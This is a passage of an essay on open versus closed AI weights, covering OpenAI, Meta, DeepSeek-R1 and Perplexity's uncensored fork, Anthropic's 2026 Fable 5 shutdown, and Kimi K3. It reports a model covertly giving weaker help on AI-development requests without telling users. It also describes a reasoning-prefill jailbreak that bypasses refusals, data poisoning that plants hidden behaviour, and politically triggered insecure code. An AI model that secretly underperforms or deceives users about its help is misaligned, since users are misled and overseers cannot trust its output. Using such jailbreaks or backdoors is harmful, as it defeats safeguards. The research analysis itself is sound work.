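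Openness might also speed up AI and leave less time to prepare for it, though Bostrom expected this effect to be modest. A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argues that OpenAI had already intensified the race by becoming a credible rival to Google's DeepMind, and that publishing its results helped create more rivals, some perhaps less careful. The pressure on DeepMind did not depend on openness, and OpenAI exerted the same pressure as a closed company after 2020.

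### What Alexander revised

In a 2026 post on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained why he had become less worried. He and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet", and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had the algorithm could be a leading AI lab. In fact, someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it but can't build the next one without enormous compute.

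OpenAI had also underestimated the importance of computing power. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less. A year later the company was calculating how many billions of dollars it would need. Bostrom was more accurate. He expected compute to be one of the main remaining differences between developers once they shared their code.

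If compute is the main obstacle, publishing weights does less harm than Alexander feared and less good than Altman hoped. Dr. Amoral, a university or a small country can't overtake Dr. Good by downloading a finished model. The remaining danger is misuse of the model itself, because running and fine-tuning it take little compute.

But technical knowledge matters as well as compute, or OpenAI would have had no reason to hide GPT-4's design and training method from competitors that also had plenty of chips. Published weights reveal much less about training than a full description would. Bostrom's argument about a shrinking lead therefore applies more strongly to publishing research than to publishing weights, although rivals can learn something from weights. It also applies mainly to developers with enough compute to use what they learn.

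### Meta's licences and changes of policy

Meta was opening up while OpenAI was becoming more secretive. In February 2023 it offered the weights of Llama, its language model, to approved researchers for non-commercial use, and somebody leaked them online within about a week. That July, Meta let the public download Llama 2 and use it commercially.

Meta called Llama open source, but the licence had restrictions that the Open Source Initiative does not accept. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission to use it. The licence also barred anyone from using the model's outputs to improve a competing language model. In 2024 Meta began to allow this if developers put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. But it later denied individuals and companies based in the European Union the rights to its models that handle images.

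The 700-million rule affected only a few firms, all large enough to be serious competitors. HashiCorp and Redis restricted their licences after competitors were already selling their software, whereas Meta protected itself against its largest rivals from the first commercial release. Everyone else could still build on Meta's model.

Zuckerberg argued for this policy in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1. He expected open models to overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken closed versions of the Unix operating system. He wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. Publishing Llama would not hurt Meta's revenue, because Meta's business was not selling access to models. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it benefits if other people improve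 the models behind its apps.

On safety, Zuckerberg argued that more people could examine an open model, and that hostile governments would probably steal closed ones anyway. He also thought that large institutions could hold off smaller attackers who had the same models, because the institutions would have more compute to run them on. This last argument is plausible, but safety would then depend on an uneven balance of power, which would offer little protection to someone whom a large institution attacks.

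Zuckerberg's commitment to openness had been conditional. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that AI more capable than humans would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. By then the Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers, and Meta was spending heavily to hire researchers from its rivals.

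Meta kept its new Muse models closed in 2026, then partly returned to open weights that August. Meta and more than a hundred other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter that year supporting open-weight AI, according to Astral Codex Ten. Meta and OpenAI now release some models openly and keep others closed.

### When developers publish

The history of OpenAI and Meta suggests that developers publish models when they are behind, or when they sell something that a free model makes more valuable, and stop when they lead. This differs from the pattern the critic described in 2010, who thought that abusive organisations keep their code closed.

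Giving away a product can raise the value of what economists call a complementary asset. Bostrom gives the example of a software firm that gives away a program and sells technical support for it. Openness also helps with hiring, because researchers build their reputations by publishing. OpenAI listed brand, recruiting and attracting outside developers among companies' reasons for releasing weights. In 2023 Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published its image generator, publicly offered to match the salaries of any OpenAI employees who wanted to work on open-source projects instead.

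Much of the record fits the view that AI companies are open when it helps them compete. OpenAI promised openness when it was far behind DeepMind and badly needed staff. It released the full GPT-2 only after others had released larger models, and it became secretive as it took the lead. It published a language model again after DeepSeek had nearly caught up. Meta published Llama when OpenAI was ahead and Meta had no model business to protect.

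But Meta closed Muse without having overtaken OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so being ahead can't be the only reason to close a model. Some developers have also published models that were ahead. CLIP and Whisper were among the best models of their kind when OpenAI released them. In 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although DeepMind was far ahead of its competitors. It was slower to share AlphaFold 3 in 2024, when a sister company was already using the technology to develop drugs. Whether a developer publishes a model seems easier to predict from what it hopes to earn from the model than from whether it is ahead.

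Openness at non-profit projects is harder to explain by commercial motives. The Allen Institute for AI has released its OLMo language models with their training data and code, which is far more than Meta or OpenAI provides. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, published models because OpenAI had not published GPT-3. Neither was protecting an advertising business or trying to win back customers. Their releases show that some developers publish on principle, so the commercial version of the selection claim does not hold for every developer.

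They are a weaker test of whether developers keep their principles once they succeed, because neither has had a model that led the field. OpenAI came close in February 2019, when it was still a non-profit and GPT-2 was the most impressive text generator available, but it held the model back. Its reasons were probably sincere, but its non-profit structure did not guarantee openness once the model seemed valuable or dangerous.

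The selection claim may also be too easy to fit to past releases. Nearly every company is behind in something, wants to hire people or sells a product that AI could improve, so almost any release can be given a commercial motive afterwards. Predicting future releases would be a better test. If the claim is right, a company that takes the lead with an open-weight model and earns most of its money from selling access to its models should withhold the weights of its next one. If several such companies keep releasing weights, the claim is wrong or at least needs another exception.

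Even so, a developer's decision to publish is poor evidence of its character. OpenAI and Meta changed their policies as their prospects changed, and neither had to become more or less abusive to do so. The critic's explanation for why open-source makers behave better therefore doesn't apply well to AI companies.

Meta can't recall the copies of Llama 3.1 that people have downloaded, just as Redis couldn't recall its last open version. Valkey's developers could continue from that version by writing more code, but people who want a successor to Llama have to pay for a new training run, wait for Meta to publish new weights, or switch to another company's open model.

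## DeepSeek-R1 and the copy with its censorship removed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. R1 also avoided or distorted subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Within a month Perplexity, an American company, released a version that would discuss them. This is the closest AI case to the ethical copy that the supporter imagined in 2010.

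### How heavily R1 was censored

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) observed in *R1dacted* that on sensitive subjects it usually skipped this step and gave a stock reply. It called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" when asked about the island's independence movement, and it refused to answer a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square.

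Naseh and colleagues compiled 96 sensitive categories, mainly from articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and tested R1 with 30 English questions on each. It censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

They also collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. After translation, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen only questions that R1 censored in English. They had to filter out harmful questions to avoid mistaking ordinary safety refusals for political censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an older set of questions about China, because many of them asked for something dangerous.

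Other tests found lower rates. China Media Project (2025) reported results from SpeechMap, a non-profit that asked several models 50 questions about China. In Chinese, R1 gave complete answers to 30% of them. The rates depend a good deal on the questions and on what counts as an answer, but all these tests found heavy censorship.

The censorship was in the weights, so it persisted when people ran R1 on their own machines. But the weights also contained much of the information missing from R1's answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics, and in nearly every case the reasoning contained more of the relevant terms. Naseh and colleagues got full answers to 97.9% of their 10,030 questions by beginning R1's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", and repeating the phrase if it didn't work the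 first time.

### How Perplexity made R1 1776

According to eWeek, the team at Perplexity, an AI search service, wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the censorship. The censorship affected more than questions about history. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gave the example of an investor who asks how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

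Human experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise questions on those topics in several languages. It used the classifier to pick out 40,000 prompts from customers who had agreed to such use, and removed personal data. Getting an accurate answer to each prompt, with the reasoning written out, was the hardest part for Perplexity, which did not disclose where the answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Finally, it fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers.

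Perplexity tested the new model with more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how often it evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the model as fully uncensored and says it did about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning tests. Perplexity released the weights on 18 February 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, so other people could modify the model in turn.

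Outside tests mostly confirmed that the censorship was gone. Microsoft made its own fork of R1 that April, and *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared R1, R1 1776 and Microsoft's fork on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 1776 answered 99.1% and Microsoft's fork 99.3%, which was 2.2 times R1's rate. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions.

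The accuracy of R1 1776's answers is less certain. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the questions and compared its answers with those they had managed to get from the original R1. One OpenAI model judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and another in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges also make mistakes, but the comparison is a good reason to doubt Perplexity's description of its model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

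Microsoft trained its fork of R1 on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics and another 110,000 meant to make it safer. In Microsoft's tests, the fork produced less than half as much harmful content as R1. A fork can therefore be more open about history and more cautious about crime than the original model, though the same kind of training can also remove refusals that protect other people.

### How the censorship came back

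Companies often compress a model before offering it to customers. One common method stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory the model needs and usually makes little difference to its answers. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested this method on a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. The compressed model refused, in both English and Chinese, to discuss ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, while the uncompressed model refused none of them.

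A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed model but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

This probably happened because fine-tuning had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding them to 8 bits undid some of those changes. Perplexity's training had added a new behavior without removing the censorship from the weights.

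### Why a censored developer published its weights

The 2010 critic's claim that abusive organisations don't publish their code is wrong as a general rule about Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek published a model with political censorship in its weights, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes many other Chinese companies that release open-weight models. All of these companies work under rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and to avoid content that could undermine national unity.

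But DeepSeek had less to lose from publishing than the critic's typical abuser. Volkswagen needed secrecy because its fraud would have ended once regulators understood the software. Anyone could discover R1's censorship by asking about Tiananmen Square, so keeping the weights secret would not have hidden it. DeepSeek probably censored R1 to satisfy the Chinese government rather than to make money from its users, so it lost little when an American company removed the censorship for customers abroad. This fits a narrower version of the selection objection, in which organisations publish when they lose little by letting users leave.

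The supporter's mechanism also worked. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed, Perplexity could have complained about the censorship but could not have removed it.

There is no sign that the fork restrained DeepSeek, though. In SpeechMap's tests in Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, and its R1 model of January 2025 did so for 30%. R1-0528, the update DeepSeek released in May 2025, gave a complete answer to only one question out of 50. In English, the update answered slightly more openly than the original R1.

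The China Media Project suggests that DeepSeek's success brought it closer government attention. By the end of February 2025, 72 local governments in China were adapting its models for their own services. Elastic and Redis had restored open licences after their customers could switch to forks, but the authorities that wanted DeepSeek's censorship had no interest in an uncensored fork.

### Who the fork helped

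Most people in China reach AI models through an app or a website, and the law requires the companies that run these to censor them. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders tested three of the country's main chatbots, and none gave any information about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. Any company that offered R1 1776 to the Chinese public would have to put the censorship back.

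It could do so without changing the weights. Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B on their own machines, and it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. The same model was much stricter on its official website, where Alibaba controls the software around it.

Someone in China with the right equipment and skills could run an uncensored fork privately, but few people will. Americans could already ask ChatGPT about Tiananmen Square. Perplexity's fork gave them a strong reasoning model they could run and change themselves, which was valuable, but it did almost nothing for people in China, who had fewer other places to ask.

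### Faults that nobody was looking for

Perplexity could remove the political censorship because it was well known. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a fault in R1 that was much harder to notice. CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and added details about the customer that should have made no difference, such as being a financial institution based in Tibet. It tried 121 variations of each task, including one with no added details, and sent each variation to R1 five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. An AI judge graded the security of the code. On 85 responses that a person had also graded, the judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

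R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the request contained no added details. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when requests mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, even though its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the work.

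Each variation produced only 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the usual rate would give. With 121 variations, one result like that could easily be due to chance. The similar results for several groups that Beijing dislikes are better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate these names with bad things, which unintentionally affected the code it wrote. If so, DeepSeek may not have known about the fault either. CrowdStrike reported it nine months after Perplexity released R1 1776. Perplexity's published tests covered sensitive questions, mathematics and reasoning, so they would not have revealed whether mentioning Tibet made the model's code less secure.

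A developer could deliberately hide a behaviour in a model with very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so someone choosing a model by those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

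Finding a deliberate trigger can be very difficult. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an attempt to find the triggers planted in three models. The investigators had an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, but it found nothing interesting. They also tried comparing a smaller practice model with the model it was built from, which requires access to the weights, but that didn't quite work either.

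Rager and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't need a list of suspected faults. They started a model's answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", let the model continue, tested whether it refused the topics it listed, and used the refused ones to search for more. On a model whose safety training was public, the method found 31 of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse. But it would miss a fault such as writing bad code for certain customers, because the model isn't refusing anything.

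Officials in the United States worry that Chinese models contain backdoors for stealing users' information. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that no solid evidence has ever supported this. Albergotti also describes an experiment in which CTGT, an American AI company, distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. In tests on 152 pairs of prompts, the new model did not show the original's censorship. The experiment covered one pair of models, and CTGT could not explain why the censorship had not carried over.

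Customers of closed models face unnoticed faults too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After this training, the model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The researchers could not run this experiment on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The researchers found no sign that Beijing had tampered with either model, and Chinese state media in the training data is a more likely cause. Users who dislike this bias have to wait for OpenAI or Anthropic to correct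 it.

### What a fork of a model lacks

LibreOffice's developers started with the source code of OpenOffice.org, which was enough to build the next version, whereas Perplexity started with a finished model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a contributor pointed out that DeepSeek had not released information about its training data or the code it used to process the data and train the model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to reproduce the missing parts.

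| What it took to build R1 | Did DeepSeek publish it? | What this means for a fork |
|---|---|---|
| The finished weights | Yes | Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 and fine-tune it |
| The training data | No | Outsiders can't find the examples that taught R1 to censor |
| The code that prepared the data and ran the training | No | Outsiders have to work out the details from DeepSeek's paper |
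| The compute for the original training run | A licence can't provide it | The fork's developers have to pay for a successor themselves |

Perplexity had to train R1 against its censorship, and compressing the model showed that the result could be fragile. With the training data, the code and enough compute, Perplexity could have removed the examples that taught R1 to censor and repeated the training.

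A forked model also goes out of date faster than a forked office suite. LibreOffice could add features from Apache's version to its own code. But when DeepSeek improved R1 in May 2025, Perplexity could have used the improvements only by starting over from the new weights and removing their censorship, which was heavier than before. Otherwise, it would be offering a model that newer ones would soon outperform.

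### Power and the cost of compute

Widder, West and Whittaker made a broader argument in *Open (For Business)* (2023), before R1 existed. They accept that the most open AI projects let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that building a large model from scratch, or running one for many people, takes resources that few besides large companies have. Publishing a model doesn't share those resources, so it doesn't by itself create real competition. It may even strengthen the company that publishes it, because outsiders improve its technology for free and build their own products to its standards.

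The forks of R1 support much of this. One came from a well-funded start-up and the other from Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud companies. Naseh and colleagues thought academic researchers could not afford to fine-tune a model of R1's size. According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, where West works, openness can challenge concentrated power, but governments also need to pay for public computing and enforce competition law much more strictly.

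Supporters of open weights can reply that being able to run and adapt a model gives people real independence, even if they could never build one. DeepSeek could not stop Perplexity from changing R1, and it can't take R1 back from anyone who has downloaded it. People could get around the censorship without retraining R1, by adding a few words at the start of its reasoning. In January 2025 Fortune ran a small model distilled from R1 on a MacBook Pro, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

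China's own AI industry is better evidence against Widder and colleagues' argument. Many Chinese developers began by building on Meta's Llama, and by late 2025 Stanford HAI judged that China's models seemed to have caught up with or overtaken the best models elsewhere. Meta's weights helped create competitors that Meta did not control. But those companies could also pay for large training runs of their own.

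Even people who only want to run R1 may depend on a company. The full model has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people need somebody to host it. By January 2026, the *MAI DS R1* page on OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, listed Microsoft's fork as unavailable there. Users could still download the weights, but they needed their own servers or another company to run the model.

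## Fable 5, Kimi K3 and who can cut off access to a model

Unlike DeepSeek, the American company Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so it can withdraw a model from every customer at once. On 12 June 2026, it withdrew its two most capable models within hours of a US government order. Five weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and that the US government had no power to withdraw.

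### The 18-day shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* called it the first export control on specific AI models rather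 than on chips.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

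Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so it argued that applying that standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

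Anthropic later reported that other models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. If the result is right, the order kept very little from attackers, because they could have used Kimi K2.7.

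Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatories by the Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that no real risk justified taking the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. They also wanted the government to make its AI rules in public and give companies time to fix a problem. In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), they wrote that Fable 5's safeguards had been so strict that security specialists joked about them on launch day.

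On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, and staff and compute for testing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The government therefore gained influence over both companies without passing a law.

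The speed of the shutdown is an argument for closed models. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the order implied, withdrawing it worldwide in an evening would have been very valuable, and no developer of an open-weight model could have done it. But the same control let one government department take the model from its users on evidence the department had not published. Users had no copy to fall back on, though they still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, so most of them had to use a worse model rather than go without AI.

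Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web. In August the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter in which five senators warned that customers who feared sudden cut-offs would turn to Chinese models. They mentioned a Chinese developer whose share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. But share prices reflect what investors expected customers to do, and a new model would have lifted Z.ai's shares somewhat anyway.

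### Anthropic's hidden limits on rival developers

Anthropic had put its own restrictions on Fable 5 before the government intervened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph about one of them in Anthropic's 319-page safety document for the model. When Fable 5 detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it would deliberately give weaker help without telling the user. Users did see a notice when a less powerful model took over requests about computer security or biology.

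Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that included the people most likely to build a competitor. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's, which would spread power less evenly. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect told *Wired* that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research, according to The Next Web (2026). Some safety researchers who usually defend the company also objected.

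Anthropic had justified the limits as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Within two days it apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. A user who runs into a limit can now go to another company, but Anthropic still decides who may use its best model for AI research.

This episode fits the 2010 supporter's view of closed software fairly well, since Anthropic had planned to give some customers worse service than they were paying for. The plan was not entirely secret, because critics learned of it from Anthropic's own document. Customers also won a partial change by complaining, without a fork. Open weights would have prevented this kind of restriction, because a developer can't watch for unwelcome requests on other people's machines. But a developer could still train a model to do worse work on certain subjects before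 publishing it, and CrowdStrike's tests of R1 suggest that users might not notice for months.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation accusation

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it is one of the largest open-weight models ever. In blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for programming the parts of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overall. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot charged $15 for a million output tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

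Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, soon accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand in breach of US export rules. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, and of switching how it accessed Fable to avoid detection. He published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment and has not said what hardware it used.

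China's Ministry of Commerce answered instead. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusation lacked evidence and ignored how little time had passed between the American and Chinese releases. The spokesperson also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models.

The point about timing is partly right. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 came out, three in June and 15 in July. That is far too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so Fable 5 can't be the source of most of K3's ability. But fine-tuning takes much less time and data. Perplexity changed R1's behaviour with 40,000 prompts, and Moonshot could have similarly used Fable 5's answers to improve a nearly finished K3. In February, Anthropic had also accused Moonshot of distilling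 its earlier models.

The best sign that Chinese developers rely on distillation is a report about Z.ai. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quoted an anonymous source who blamed the delay of Z.ai's next flagship model partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Those safeguards are unlikely to have delayed a model that did not depend on American models' answers. But the source was one person talking about a different company, so the specific charge against K3 remains plausible but unproven.

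The accusation of a double standard is partly right. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model it released the day before K3 came out. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking the terms on which American companies sell access. He made a similar distinction himself, defending ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation and condemning only covert, large-scale distillation.

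Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers can't sell to without a licence. An interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

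Such a listing probably would not have kept K3 from Americans. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) predicted that a listing would in effect cut off American access to a developer's models. But Z.ai was on the list when it released GLM-5.2, and an American company used that model in July to investigate a break-in. Sanctions might have kept American money away from Moonshot, which was raising funds at the time, but they could not have erased the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

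### The open letter

Talk of restrictions led 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, to publish a letter on 24 July. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed that weekend, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the text and lists the signatories.

The signatories argued that open weights widen access, because a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for simple tasks. This is plainly true. The delivery company DoorDash already gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, and the coding company Cursor built an AI agent with help from a Kimi model.

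They also expected open weights to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and app developers. K3 supports this, since it gave customers a near rival to Fable 5 for less than a third of the price. But it doesn't show that many companies can compete at that level. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May alone, and its backers include China's largest technology firms.

The letter's strongest claim is about control. Customers who hold the weights can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and avoid depending on one provider. The signatories did not mention Fable 5, though its shutdown six weeks earlier would have been their best example.

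On safety, they conceded that developers can't control weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that a few closed models are "single points of failure", which attackers can breach and whose faults outsiders may not detect. They thought that the more people can test a model, the sooner somebody will find its flaws and develop safeguards. The argument about finding flaws is sound, but the one about safeguards is weaker, because people who want to misuse an open model won't install them.

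The signatories ended the letter by asking policymakers for more compute for researchers and start-ups, and for no premature restrictions on open models. They defended distillation as a common technique and asked for targeted legal remedies against unlawful uses of it, a position close to the one Kratsios had already taken.

Most of the signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out servers to run them on. DoorDash and Perplexity would pay more for AI if the cheap models disappeared. OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models, but they risked little by signing because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. Before it signed, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

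Redis and Elastic also signed, although both had once restricted their own licences. So did EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which have little money at stake. The signatures are evidence of how many American companies now depend on open weights, but they don't make the arguments stronger or weaker.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. The investor Bill Gurley attributed this to its business strategy, and David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for at least some uses, strengthen competition.

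His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. The danger would be the same whether or not the government's models were open. He wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry.

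This is a better version of the critic's 2010 claim that organisations with bad intentions don't publish their work. It also suggests that K3 was an odd model for the US government to be alarmed about. American and British government testers were able to examine K3 within a week of its release, and they judged its hacking ability to be well below that of other frontier models. They could not have tested a model that only the Chinese army had.

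Amodei went a little too far in calling openness irrelevant to this danger, though. The Chinese government can get a model from a Chinese company whether or not the company publishes it. Poorer authoritarian governments with no AI developers of their own can't get unpublished models that way. By publishing Kimi K3, Moonshot gave them a model they could run without anybody's permission.

He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would act against human wishes. He thought open weights could make this worse, because developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disagreed with the signatories' view that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more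 than attackers, and wanted tests to settle such questions.

Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling. He argued that China can't make enough chips of its own, so without American ones it can't build better models than the United States. These measures would deliberately keep power uneven. Someone in India or Brazil who distrusts both governments might not find that reassuring, especially after an American order had cut off their access to Fable 5 too.

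He also wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, because it needs much less compute than ordinary training and so lets Chinese companies partly get around chip limits. But distillation is hard to identify. Supporters of open models told Axios that treating it as theft could end up restricting models built independently, and Kratsios's unsupported accusation shows how easily that might happen.

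The last proposal was mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testing matters more for open weights because developers can't fix copies that have already been downloaded. When Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter for every user within three weeks, but Moonshot could not have done the same for downloaded copies of K3. Amodei admitted that the tests would have to be global and include China. He thought this might be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. A government that can block releases also needs clear rules, or it may act on undisclosed evidence, as the Commerce Department did in June.

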